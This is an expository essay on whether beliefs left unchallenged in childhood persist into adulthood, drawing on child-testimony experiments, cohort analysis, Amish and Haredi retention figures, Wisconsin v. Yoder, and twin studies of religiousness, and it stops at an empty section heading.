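# Childhoods without criticism: how unchallenged early beliefs persist into adulthood, and whether intelligence protects against them

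## The question and how it can be tested

A sheltered upbringing is a childhood without criticism of the family's or community's core beliefs. Some religious communities create one deliberately by running their own schools and keeping out newspapers, television or the internet. Governments have done the same for whole countries through textbooks and censorship. It can also arise without planning in a town where everyone holds the same beliefs.

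People often say that growing up with unchallenged beliefs affects a person for life, however clever the person is. This combines three claims. The first is that the beliefs people learn as children tend to last. This is a claim about retention, which means still holding a belief, or belonging to a group, in adulthood that one grew up with. The second is that these beliefs last because nobody criticised them. The third is that high cognitive ability, as measured by intelligence and reasoning tests, does not help a person notice a false childhood belief and drop it.

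Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A belief may last because it is correct, or because giving it up would mean losing a marriage and a job, and a lack of criticism doesn't explain its persistence in either case. The claim about intelligence could mean that intelligent people keep their childhood beliefs about as often as everyone else or, more strongly, that they keep them more firmly because they are better at defending them. Scoring well on an intelligence test is also different from being willing to question one's own views, so a finding about one need not hold for the other.

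A person's epistemic environment is the people, institutions and media that give them information and teach them whom to trust. It can lack criticism in two ways. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear opposing views. In an echo chamber, they do hear outsiders, but their own side has discredited those outsiders in advance. A child from a bubble may change their mind on first meeting a good objection, while a child from an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss it.

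### Why children take so much on trust

Nobody can check most of what they learn. In *The Parameters of Educability*, Leslie Valiant (2024), a Harvard computer scientist who has built a mathematical model of the human ability to absorb knowledge, writes that the capacity to learn from instruction includes no capacity to verify the instruction. A student of quantum mechanics, for example, cannot repeat all the experiments behind the lectures. Young children can check even less. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, list what a child might have to accept on an ordinary school day: that a muscle the size of a fist pumps the blood, that the Moon only seems to change shape, and that one of the child's distant ancestors was a fish.

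Psychologists call this kind of learning "learning from testimony." For some twenty years, Paul Harris of Harvard, Melissa Koenig and others have studied how children decide whose testimony to accept. The basic experiment comes from *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004). Three- and four-year-olds watched two adults name familiar things, one correctly and the other wrongly. Both adults then named objects the children had never seen. Children who could say which adult had been unreliable preferred the other adult's names for the new objects.

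Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, tested how precisely children make this judgement. They showed about forty children films of two women naming familiar objects such as a brush and a doll, then giving rival invented names to unfamiliar ones such as a toilet flapper. A child who guessed would side with the accurate woman half the time. When one woman had always been right and the other always wrong, four-year-olds sided with the accurate one 88% of the time and three-year-olds 67%. When the more accurate woman made one mistake in four and the other was still always wrong, four-year-olds sided with her 80% of the time. Three-year-olds did so only 50% of the time, apparently because a single error was enough to make them distrust her.

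Preschoolers are somewhat cautious about what they are told, but their caution has limits. In one experiment in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an adult misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. Children she misled with an arrow soon learned to search in the other place, but those she misled by speaking to them kept believing her. According to Valiant's summary of the research, children up to about three believe a familiar person over a stranger even when they know the familiar person has made mistakes, but by five they prefer the stranger with the better record.

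All these experiments depend on the child already knowing what a brush is. Children have nothing to compare an adult's word with when the subject is God, germs or the age of the Earth, and their confidence follows what the people around them say. Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues (2007), in *Imagination and Testimony in the Child’s Construction of Reality*, found in four experiments that children were confident that germs, oxygen, Santa Claus and God exist. Ma, Payir and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony*, argue that scientific and religious beliefs both come mainly from what others say, because even apparent direct experience of an invisible thing usually rests on someone else's account of it.

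Children do fall back on other cues. Bernard and colleagues had 225 children aged four to eleven listen to two puppets talk about an invented thing, a dibleur. One said that "a dibleur is a dibleur" and the other said that a dibleur is a bird. Even the youngest preferred to learn from the second puppet, and they stopped preferring it only when its statements were plainly false. Harris told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that children also have "quite good antennae" for how far adults agree. Informativeness and agreement are sensible cues in most places, but both would favour a community whose members all teach the same detailed doctrine. The value of agreement depends on people having found out separately, and *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (2025) describes it as unclear whether children of this age notice when several informants share a single source.

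Children may not believe a parent about everything else just because the parent has been right about dogs and hot stoves. Guan (2026) reports in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, a review of the child studies, that children expect a specialist's knowledge to stop at the edge of the specialty, and that they generalise incompetence more readily than expertise. A child who is shown early on that outsiders are wrong about something might therefore trust them less for a long time, although none of these experiments tested that over years.

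How parents respond to disagreement varies by subject as well as by family. Fong, Meighan and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning of scientific and religious views*, asked 297 adults in Malaysia and Australia how their parents would respond if they came to hold different views. Among the Malaysians who gave a clear answer, 66% described parents who would correct or reject a dissenting religious view, compared with 21% for a scientific one. The Australian figures were 28% and 19%. These answers are recollections and guesses from psychology students in Australia and volunteers recruited through social media in Malaysia, so they are a poor guide to either country. They do suggest that the same parents can accept disagreement about science but not about religion.

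### Why likeness between parents and children proves little

Grown children resemble their parents in belief. For instance, *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (2026) reports that young Americans whose parents took part in religious ritual more often were more likely to believe in God. The paper urges caution about what this resemblance means.

Parents pass on genes as well as opinions, and genes may affect the temperament that makes a belief attractive. Parents and children also learn from the same society. Later, adult surroundings can help sustain a belief. *Generations and political change* (2025) describes work by Ares and Van Ditmars on household surveys in Britain and Switzerland. They found that people from different social classes already differed in their political attitudes by early adulthood, and that the differences consolidated as people started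 work and settled into a class of their own. Someone who believes at forty-five what they believed at fifteen may have spent the intervening thirty years among colleagues who agreed. Many people also marry within the group and stay in the district where they grew up, so the influence of their adult surroundings can be mistaken for that of childhood.

A high retention rate can be misleading because it leaves out the children of nonbelievers. Suppose nine in ten adults in a town hold some belief, and a study follows 1,000 of their children to age thirty, 900 with believing parents and 100 without. If 810 of the 900 believe, retention is 90%. If 90 of the other 100 also believe, the children were equally likely to believe whichever kind of parents they had, though parents as a group may still matter because they make up most of the town. If only 20 of the 100 believe, retention is still 90%,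 but there is a 70-point gap to explain, and family becomes a serious candidate.

The same town can illustrate the other two claims. Suppose 300 of the 900 believers' children went to a school outside the town, where teachers presented the standard objections to the belief. If 270 of them still believe at thirty, the rate is again 90%, and a lack of criticism cannot be what sustains the belief. To test the claim about intelligence, one would sort the 900 by test score and see whether high scorers gave up the belief more often. In a real town, however, the parents who choose the outside school are probably less devout to begin with. Families that shelter their children also differ from other families in income and much else, so a plain comparison cannot separate the effect of criticism from the effects of these differences.

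### Designs that do better

The ideal experiment would randomly assign newborns to sheltered or unsheltered childhoods, but that would be unethical. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, in which outside events, rather than the people being studied, determine who is exposed to something.

One such event is the year of one's birth. People born a few years apart may have had quite different schooling, as did Germans who went to school under the Nazi regime and those who came just before or after them. Comparing birth cohorts has a well-known trap, and Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, set it out clearly. A person's answer in a survey may depend on their age (*a*), on the year of the survey, or period (*p*), and on their birth cohort (*c*). The usual model adds up one term for each:

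support = α(*a*) + β(*p*) + γ(*c*), where *c* = *p* − *a*

Any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third, so the data cannot separate their linear effects. Adding one unit of support for every calendar year and subtracting one for every year of age and every year of birth leaves everyone's predicted support unchanged. For a 40-year-old who answers in 2000, and so was born in 1960, the changes are +2000, −40 and −1960, which sum to zero. A steady decline from older to younger cohorts can therefore be described equally well as an effect of ageing plus an effect of the times, and more data cannot settle which description is right.

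Tilting the whole line cannot explain a sudden step, where people born in one year differ sharply from those born the year after but neighbouring years differ only a little. Reforms are useful because they can create such steps. If a government changes the curriculum on a fixed date, pupils on either side of it are nearly alike in age and circumstances. If some provinces or states change earlier than others, the late ones show what would have happened without the change. The weak point is the assumption that the places would otherwise have changed in step. Researchers can check whether they did so before the reform, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

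Adoption separates genes from upbringing because adopted children are not related to the parents who raise them. Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer genes. Both methods estimate the effect of the shared environment, which is everything other than shared genes that makes people raised together alike. This includes the parents' teaching, but also the neighbourhood and the school, so a large effect of the shared environment would not show that a lack of criticism was responsible.

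Finally, researchers can randomise access to information. For example, they can give some people a way round a censor and compare them with others who wanted the same thing but lost the draw. This gives the clearest evidence about cause. However, these experiments usually involve people in their late teens or older and last months, so they test whether late criticism can dislodge a belief, not whether the same criticism at the age of seven would have prevented it.

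### The impressionable years

Timing matters because many social scientists think that people are most open to lasting influence in adolescence and early adulthood, known as the impressionable years. Some of the best evidence comes from American voting. Ghitza and colleagues avoided the cohort problem by measuring the events themselves. They scored each year by how far the president's approval rating was from 50%, so a 71% rating for the Republican Eisenhower counted as 21 points towards the Republicans, and an 88% rating for the Democrat Kennedy counted as 38 points towards the Democrats. They then used 215,693 survey responses to estimate how much the events at each age affect a person's later votes. Events between the ages of 14 and 24 had the most effect, and a generation's preference was more or less fixed by 40. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were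 consistently 5 to 10 points more Democratic than those born in 1968. The pattern was strongest among white voters outside the South and fairly weak among minority voters, so it does not apply equally to everyone.

Young adults might change their views more than older adults only because more happens to them. *Opening "Openness to Change"* controls for this by using the Watergate scandal, which people of all ages had been exposed to. Its results support the view that the young are more sensitive to new information.

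La Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer (2025), in *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, studied political trust using yearly Dutch surveys from 2018 to 2022, one of adults and one of pupils from the age of 12. They asked whether a change in someone's trust tends to last, so that the next change starts from the new level, or whether the person drifts back to a personal baseline. Adolescents' changes lasted, while adults drifted back. They acknowledge that earlier findings are mixed: some researchers saw trust already fairly steady between 16 and 18, and others found that political attitudes do not grow more stable after 18. For values in general, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) calls the evidence for stability from young adulthood onwards scarce and largely inconclusive. The evidence for a formative period in youth is decent for politics and weaker elsewhere, and no one has established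 when that period ends.

If the window does run from about 14 to 24, that counts against the idea that early childhood settles what people believe. Someone who first meets criticism of their beliefs at 18, at university or in a city job, would still meet it within the window. A community that wanted to keep its young people would have to shelter them through their teens and into marriage, as some roughly do.

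### Persistence and error

Much of the best data on retention concerns religion, because surveys have long asked people which faith they grew up in and which they hold now. But religion is an awkward test of whether people escape *false* beliefs, because people disagree about which faiths are false. If 90% of the children of some church stay in it, that shows persistence, but only someone who has already decided that the church is wrong can count those 90% as being in error. The same problem affects findings about intelligence. If clever people leave religion more often, an atheist will say that they saw through it, and a believer may say that they had more reasons to fit in at university. Contradictory faiths cannot both be right where they contradict each other, so some retention must be retention of error, but we cannot tell from the figures which retention that is.

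Some religious beliefs are false whether or not God exists. For example, some Christians teach that the Earth is a few thousand years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. An adult who keeps that belief is mistaken, but the belief is not necessarily entrenched. An entrenched belief survives contact with good evidence against it, and this person may never have met that evidence.

Being mistaken does not show that someone reasons badly. *Believing to belong* sets out the philosopher Neil Levy's view that creationists and people who reject climate science or vaccines are no less rational than others, but have been unlucky in the chain of people who passed information to them. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023) point to evidence that people also differ in what they accept as a justification. Those who more readily accept religious or intuitive grounds for a belief are much more likely to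 endorse creationist accounts of human origins. If Levy is right, an intelligent person relying on bad sources will reach the same false belief as a less intelligent one, and changing sources will help. If standards of justification are the obstacle, new sources may do little, because the person will judge them by the old standards.

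## Closed religious communities: the Amish and the Hasidim

The Amish and the Hasidim raise children about as far from outside criticism as anyone does in a modern democracy. The Amish, who travel by horse and buggy, are Christians descended from German-speaking migrants who began arriving in Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at 421,200. The Hasidim are Jews whose spiritual movement arose in Eastern Europe in the 18th and 19th centuries. They are part of the ultra-Orthodox, or Haredi, population, which numbers more than 1.3 million in Israel. Most statistics on who leaves the community cover Haredim as a whole, so the figures for Hasidim alone are uncertain.

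### How the communities limit outside influence

Amish children leave school after eighth grade, at about 14. The first private Amish school opened in Delaware in 1925, and in 1937 more than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites signed a petition against a Pennsylvania law that raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*. The Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports about 2,000 private Amish schools with some 55,000 pupils, in an Amish population of 282,000. In Indiana and Iowa, Amish pupils scored above the state average on standardised tests, so the schools seem to teach basic skills well. But their pupils miss high school, including its biology lessons and non-Amish classmates.

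The Amish speak a German dialect among themselves and use English for school and for dealing with outsiders. Hasidic communities have similarly kept speaking Yiddish, which declined among most other Jews (Benedict, 2022). A child in either community therefore learns to talk and argue mostly with people who share the community's beliefs.

Haredi schools in Israel often teach little beyond religious texts. Rossella Tercatin interviewed Yehuda Moses, who grew up in the Belz Hasidic community and began to leave it at 25, for *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*. He had not known how the human body works and had thought prayer alone could cure an illness.

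Some Amish congregations ban mobile phones, while others allow them. Some ultra-Orthodox rabbis call the internet more threatening than the Holocaust, according to Princeton University Press, but bans are hard to enforce. Smartphones are officially forbidden among Israeli Haredim, yet 80% of visits to the website of Hillel, a group that helps people leave the community, come from smartphones, according to Tablet's *Finding a New Path*.

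Teaching can isolate children even when they have contact with outsiders. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in *What Shall We Tell the Children?* (1997) that if parents dress a boy as a Hasid, have him spend his weekends on the Torah and tell him that gentiles are dirty, they could send him to any school in the world and he would remain a Hasid. In the terms used earlier, the restricted schooling creates an epistemic bubble, and the teaching about gentiles creates an echo chamber.

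### What leaving costs

The Amish baptise only adults. From about the age of 16, young people go through *Rumspringa*, or "running around", when they socialise without supervision by parents or church, usually with other Amish youths. They then decide whether to accept baptism. Greksa and Korbin (2002) explain in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* that those who decline will see less of their families and get less support from them. Those who accept and leave later face excommunication and shunning, which often cut them off completely. Leaving is therefore easiest before baptism, but even then the person has only an eighth-grade education and has to find work outside the community.

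The hardships are better documented for former Haredim. Out for Change, an Israeli organisation that helps people who leave, combined official surveys with its own survey of 1,206 former Haredim. It found that 58% of the men who had left worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33% of current Haredi men and 35% of non-Haredi men. Only 54% of leavers were satisfied with their finances, compared with 73% of current Haredim.

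Family ties usually survive. Only 10% of the people in the organisation's survey had lost all contact with their parents. The emotional effects of leaving are harder to judge. In the official data, 25% of former Haredim reported loneliness, about the same as in the non-Haredi population, but in the organisation's survey 75% did. People who come into contact with a support organisation may be unusually lonely, or, as the researcher Leah Bloy suggested to Tercatin, Haredim may be less willing to admit difficulties to a government survey.

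### How many stay

About 85% of people born Amish remain Amish, and the share who leave seems to have fallen recently, the demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State. His data covered roughly 90% of the Amish population. Elizabethtown College also puts the average share who stay at 85% or more.

Amish retention varies widely between affiliations, which are groups of congregations that share similar rules. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97% of their children, the Old Order 86% and the more liberal New Order 60%, according to figures cited by Damon Hickey (2011) in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*. The Associated Press reported the same pattern nationally, with fewer than 6% leaving the most traditional groups and about half leaving the most progressive.

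Some of this gradient comes from how leaving is defined. Progressive Amish live much like members of neighbouring churches that allow cars, so a young person can join one of those churches, keep nearly all their beliefs, and still be counted as having left. People who leave the strictest groups have no such similar church to join, and according to Hickey they are more likely to join no church at all.

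Retention has also risen over time. Greksa and Korbin used the 1993 directory of the Amish settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, which lists families and what became of their adult children. The share who were no longer Amish fell steeply between birth cohorts:

| Year of birth | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–47 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–57 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
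| 1958–67 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The oldest group contains only 181 people, and a few of the youngest group, who were 25 to 35, may have left afterwards. But most people who leave do so as young adults, and the decline is too large for late departures to explain. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, the rate of leaving fell from about 18% to 5% between 1920 and 1969.

In Israel, by contrast, the rate at which people leave the Haredi community fell and then rose. About 13% of people born between 1957 and 1961 and raised Haredi no longer identify as Haredi, and the rate was higher in earlier generations. It then fell to around 7.5%. Adar Anisman, the head of research at Out for Change, attributes the fall to the community closing itself off from the 1970s, which made leaving harder. The rate has since risen from 8.9% of those born in 1982–86 to 12.5% of those born in 1997–2001. Former members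 and researchers offer explanations including poverty, smartphones and the growth of support groups, but nobody has separated their effects.

In the United States, retention seems to have risen among Orthodox Jews, a category that includes the less secluded Modern Orthodox. Jewish Journal's *The Formerly Orthodox American Jews* quotes a Pew Research Center survey in which 22% of people aged 65 and over who were raised Orthodox were still Orthodox, compared with 41% of those aged 50 to 64 and 83% of those under 30. The youngest had had less time to leave, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 61-point gap.

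### Comparison with open societies

Many more people leave the religion of their childhood in societies without such barriers. Becka Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found in a Pew report, *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, that 35% of American adults had moved on from the religion of their youth. Of all adults, 86% grew up in a religion and 56% still identify with it, so about 65% of those raised in a religion have kept it. The share is 70% for Protestants, 57% for Catholics and 54% for Latter-day Saints. In another Pew study, of 36 countries, half of South Korean adults and more than a third of Dutch adults had left their childhood faith (The Washington Times, 2025).

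The Amish retention figure of 85% is more impressive than it looks beside Pew's figures. Pew counts a Methodist who becomes a Baptist as staying Protestant, whereas an Amish person who becomes a Mennonite counts as leaving the Amish. By Pew's broader standard, most people who leave the Haredi world would count as staying, since they are still Jewish.

However, Alper and colleagues found that 82% of Americans raised in highly religious households still identify with their childhood religion, compared with 47% of those from the least religious households. Most of these highly religious families presumably did not take their children out of school at 14 or raise them speaking a German dialect. Even allowing for Pew's broader definition, this suggests that a committed family can keep most of its children in its religion without a closed community. But the ratings of how religious a household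 was come from adults' memories, and people who have left a religion may remember their upbringing as less religious than those who stayed.

Of the Americans who had switched religion, 85% had done so by age 30, and 46% as children or teenagers. The Amish ask people to decide on baptism during those years, and anyone who accepts faces much harsher consequences for switching later.

### Why people stay

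Among the Amish in Geauga, departures from the church fell to their lowest level as contact with outsiders grew, which suggests that a lack of contact was not what kept people Amish. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of male household heads who farmed fell from 31% to 17%, while many more went to work in factories and on building sites, some beside non-Amish colleagues. Young women also often took outside jobs before marriage. Among families where the father worked in a factory or the lumber industry, 13% had lost at least one child from the church, compared with 15% of farming families.

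This evidence is not conclusive. In an older study of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, non-farmers' children were 5.7 times more likely to leave than farmers' children. Working beside outsiders also does not necessarily mean hearing them criticise one's religion, and an Amish teenager may already distrust non-Amish opinions before starting at the factory.

Greksa and Korbin suggest that more contact with the outside world may let young people judge both ways of life better, and that most then prefer the Amish one. Hickey emphasises that the gap between the two widened as American life came to require more education and became more offensive to Amish values, so leaving became harder and less attractive. He also compares the Amish with the Quakers, who once dressed and spoke distinctively too. Quaker children were members from birth, with no trial period and no adult decision to join. Quakers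 who were expelled for breaking the rules often kept close ties with the community, so they lost little by being expelled. Over the nineteenth century the Quakers lost so many young people that their communities had to relax their rules or die out.

Affiliations differ in shunning as well as schooling. The Andy Weaver group, which keeps 97% of its children, takes a strict view of shunning and does not let young people keep cars at home, according to Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?*. Its high retention could come from these penalties, from a sheltered upbringing, or from the teaching that those who leave will go to hell. Hickey points out that nobody can isolate the effect of stopping school at eighth grade, because there is no group of high-school-educated Amish for comparison.

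Family may also affect who stays. In Geauga, only 22% of families with adult children had any who left the church, and 22 families out of 674 accounted for 37% of everyone who left. When the eldest child left, at least one younger sibling followed in 60% of families, compared with 15% of families where the eldest stayed and a younger sibling left. A sibling outside the community can offer a place to stay and an example of how to manage, which makes leaving easier. But siblings also share a home and many genes, and either could make all of them more inclined to leave.

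The departure of some members could by itself raise Amish retention over several generations. The children of people who leave grow up outside, so each generation of Amish parents consists almost entirely of people who chose to stay. If they pass on whatever made them stay, by example or by inheritance, fewer of their children will leave even if the upbringing doesn't change. Converts do little to dilute the effect. Anderson found only 154 over the past 70 or 80 years, many of whom later left, as the website Amish America notes.

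### Staying without believing

Membership figures do not measure belief, because some people stay in a community after they lose their faith. For *Hidden Heretics* (2020), the anthropologist Ayala Fader spent five years with ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York who lead what she calls double lives, and with the rabbis, life coaches and religious therapists who tried to help or discipline them. These men and women no longer believed that God gave the Torah to Jews at Mount Sinai, but they kept the commandments in public to protect their families and broke them in secret. Fader interviewed 20 men and 20 women, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropologist profiles 20 men, 20 women living double lives*. Jewish Review of Books' *Double Lifers* reports that people living double lives found one another through anonymous blogs from about 2002.

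Nobody knows how many Orthodox Jews are secret doubters. The Jewish Chronicle gives estimates from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The Forward's *Ex-Orthodox Feel Pushed From Their Communities* describes a survey of 885 people who had given up Orthodox beliefs, a third of whom had not physically left their communities. Counting departures can therefore miss a substantial share of those who stop believing. The survey does not show what share of all Orthodox Jews are secret doubters, because it covered only people who had already given up the beliefs.

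Mennonite World Review describes a double life as impossible among the Amish, because everyone knows everyone and nothing is hidden. That may be true of conduct, since it is hard to hide a car in a settlement of a few dozen families. Private doubt is much easier to hide, and nobody has measured it.

Many people who leave Haredi communities keep their core religious beliefs, despite years of contact with people who reject them. Among former Haredim in the Out for Change study, 46% still called themselves religious and another 20% traditional-religious, while 18% had become secular. Anisman describes leaving as more sociological than religious. If these proportions hold for the youngest cohort, 12.5% of whom have left, about 2% of people raised Haredi in that cohort have become secular.

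Moses took more than twenty years to become completely secular. His doubts began with events inside his community, not with an outsider's arguments. The grand rabbi excommunicated him for criticising a plan to raise money for a new synagogue from members who had little, and Moses began to wonder how supposedly righteous people could behave so badly.

### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

American law allows Amish parents to end their children's schooling early because of a 1972 Supreme Court decision. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, who were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, a Conservative Amish Mennonite, stopped sending their 14- and 15-year-old children to school after eighth grade, and a court fined them five dollars each. The parents argued that high school would expose the children to worldly values at a decisive age and endanger the children's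 salvation and the community.

The Supreme Court ruled for the parents under the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion. Writing for the Court, Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the Amish way of life was inseparable from their faith. He held that one or two more years of school would do little for the state's interests, because the Amish gave their teenagers practical training and were productive and law-abiding. Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave and would then need an education. Burger called this speculative and saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but wrote that the record contained evidence of many children leaving. Later figures support White's view. In Geauga, about 17% of those born between 1938 and 1947 had left, and one estimate for the larger Holmes County settlement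 is 23% of those born between 1935 and 1944.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had weighed only the parents' interests against the state's. He wrote that "the future of the student, not the future of the parents" was at stake. A child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition. Only Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that her own religious views were against going to high school, so Douglas accepted the ruling in her father's case and dissented in the other two. He wanted the courts to hear from the other children before deciding those cases.

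The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and had never claimed that any parent was keeping a child at home against the child's wishes. Asking the children, as Douglas proposed, also has a weakness. A 14-year-old raised among the Amish may sincerely say that she doesn't want high school, but her answer will partly reflect the upbringing in dispute.

### Whether children have a right to protection from bad ideas

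In his lecture for Amnesty International, Humphrey went much further than Douglas. He argued that children have a right not to have their minds "crippled by exposure to other people's bad ideas," whoever those people are. He thought parents should be no freer to teach the literal truth of the Bible than to knock their children's teeth out.

Humphrey argued that it is wrong to teach children a belief system if it will leave them with beliefs they probably wouldn't have chosen with access to the alternatives. If we don't know what they would have chosen, he thought we should hold off teaching it. He believed that only science clearly passes this test, because it gives reasons that learners can check for themselves, and he concluded that society has a duty to teach it to every child.

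Humphrey's main evidence was the Vietnam-era draft. Young Amish men had usually received farm deferments, but during the war many had to spend two years working in public hospitals. Many of them chose not to go home, and Amish leaders negotiated an arrangement that sent future draftees to Amish-run farms. Humphrey took this as a sign that Amish beliefs could not survive open competition.

The draft was close to a natural experiment, because the government rather than the men decided who went. But two years in a hospital also gave them wages, work experience and non-Amish friends, so it made leaving easier as well as exposing them to new ideas. Humphrey gives no numbers, and the Geauga records show no clear effect. The draft took only men, yet among people born between 1938 and 1947 slightly more women than men left. In the next cohort 13.1% of men and 9.0% of women left, but that gap could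 be due to chance. The records cover only one settlement, and nobody recorded how many of its men served in hospitals, so they can't establish whether the draft had an effect.

Humphrey also cited how rarely outsiders take up such faiths, and the small number of Amish converts, 154, supports him on that point. However, the Amish don't seek converts, and a newcomer has to learn a dialect and give up driving. Humphrey's claim that people virtually never go back from science to superstition is harder to assess. Pew found that 26% of Americans raised without a religion now have one, but most people who join a church don't reject science by doing so.

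Humphrey recognized that his test is almost impossible to apply, because the draftees were nearly grown before they met any alternative. Similarly, most departing Haredim remain religious after meeting the alternatives, which might show either that they would have chosen the faith freely or that an early upbringing is hard to undo.

The Court in *Yoder* had defended diversity by noting that medieval religious orders preserved important values while isolated from the world. Humphrey answered that monks chose their life as adults, whereas the Amish children had it chosen for them. In *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, John Tillson, a philosopher who opposes initiating children into a religion, answers several defences that concern the family. One comes from Michael Hand, who argues that young children reasonably defer to their parents, so parents who pass on a faith in this way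 do little harm. Hand considers indoctrination worse because its non-rational means leave people with beliefs that resist correction. Tillson replies that a faith covering everything from morality to the meaning of life resists correction however a child acquires it, because the child will use it to decide whom to trust.

More than a third of American adults have left their childhood religion, which supports Hand in the case of ordinary religious upbringing. Tillson's worry fits the strictest communities better, though some of their members also stay because of what they would lose by leaving.

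Terence McLaughlin held that children lose something if their parents do not share their faith with them. Tillson answers that mixed-faith families manage to be close, and that children can learn what their parents believe without having to take part. Anca Gheaus suggests initiating children into several contradictory religions, so that they would experience faith from within but be less likely to become closed off in any one of them. Tillson finds this attractive but doubts that it is really initiation, and a closed community could not accept it without opening up to other faiths.

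Matthew Clayton objects to Tillson's view of what governments may teach, and his objection would also count against Humphrey's remedy. He thinks it is unjust for a state to make citizens pay for or live under schooling that promotes ethical or religious claims they reject, even if those claims are true. He makes an exception for science that people need to act as free and equal citizens. Tillson replies that a government cannot identify that science without first judging what is true.

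White's opinion in *Yoder* points to a more modest policy than Humphrey's. He thought that a state may prepare children for a life they might later choose, whatever their parents teach them about God. A government could do that by requiring mathematics, English and science up to 16 without regulating religious teaching. The low-skilled jobs of former Haredi men suggest that such schooling would make leaving easier. Strict communities would probably resist it for that reason.

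## Twins and adopted children

When several siblings leave the Amish, their shared home or their shared genes could be responsible, and researchers cannot separate the two using church directories. Behaviour geneticists, who study how genes and surroundings contribute to differences between people, try to separate these influences by studying twins and adopted children. Most of their data on belief come from ordinary families rather than closed communities.

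### How twin studies work

A twin study estimates how much of the difference between people comes from their genes and how much from their environments. If religiousness has a heritability of 40%, genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in the sample. This doesn't mean that 40% of one person's faith comes from their genes.

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any greater resemblance in religiousness between identical twins must come from their extra genetic similarity. That extra similarity is only half of the varying genes, so researchers double the difference in resemblance between the two kinds of twins to estimate the full genetic share. Any resemblance between identical twins that genes don't explain comes from their shared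 environment. Differences between identical twins reflect everything else, including separate friends, accidents and errors in the questionnaire.

Written with correlations, where 1 means that twins' scores match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, the method is:

genes = 2 × (*r*identical − *r*fraternal)

shared environment = *r*identical − genes

everything else = 1 − *r*identical

Among female twins born in Minnesota, the correlation in religiousness at age 20 was 0.76 for identical twins and 0.59 for fraternal twins (Koenig, McGue and Iacono, 2008, *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*). Genes therefore account for 2 × (0.76 − 0.59) = 0.34, or 34% of the variation. The shared environment accounts for 0.76 − 0.34 = 0.42, or 42%, and everything else for the remaining 24%. The paper's full statistical model, which uses data from several ages at once,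 gives 27% for genes, 49% for the shared environment and 24% for everything else.

The two methods sometimes agree less well. At age 25 the correlations were 0.75 for identical twins and 0.39 for fraternal twins, so the simple calculation gives 72% for genes and 3% for the shared environment, while the model gives 46% and 30%. Only 80 complete pairs of fraternal twins took part at that age, and the model's margin of error for the shared environment runs from 9% to 49%.

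The method's assumptions can also bias the results in either direction. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, some of the effect of upbringing will look genetic. But religious people tend to marry each other, with correlations between spouses of around 0.6 to 0.8. Fraternal twins whose parents are genetically similar share more than half of the relevant genes, so some of their genetic resemblance will look like an effect of upbringing.

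### Religiousness before and after leaving home

Koenig and her colleagues found their twins through birth records and asked them nine questions, such as how often they prayed, attended services and read scripture, and how important religion was to them. One group answered at about ages 14 and 18, and another at about 20 and 25. For an earlier study, published in 2005, Koenig, McGue and two colleagues had surveyed 169 pairs of identical and 104 pairs of fraternal male twins, aged 33 on average. The men rated their current religiousness and, from memory, their religiousness while growing up.

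| Sample | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 14 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| Women aged 18 | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| Women aged 20 | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| Women aged 25 | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| Men, recalling adolescence | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Men aged about 33 | 44% | 18% | 38% |

Among 14-year-olds, nearly all the resemblance between twins came from the environment they shared. By adulthood, genes mattered more than the shared environment. *The etiology of stability and change in religious values and religious attendance*, a later study of both sexes, also found that heritability rose between adolescence and early adulthood.

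Part of this change probably reflects parents' control over what their children did. Several of the nine questions concern things that parents can require of a 14-year-old, such as going to church or joining a youth group, and that children can stop doing when they leave home. Average attendance among the Minnesota women fell from somewhat more than monthly at 14 to less than monthly at 25, and for attendance alone the effect of the shared environment had dropped to zero by age 20. The men's figures have a different weakness, since a man's present faith may affect his memory of how religious he was at 15.

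The effect of the shared family environment on the women's overall religiousness lasted to age 25, but by then it explained less of the difference between one woman and another. The estimated shared influences at 25 were the same as those at 20, and those at 18 were almost the same as those at 14. New influences between 20 and 25 came entirely from experiences that only one twin had. Koenig and colleagues suggest marriage, the death of a friend or a serious illness as examples.

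### Which religion, and how religious

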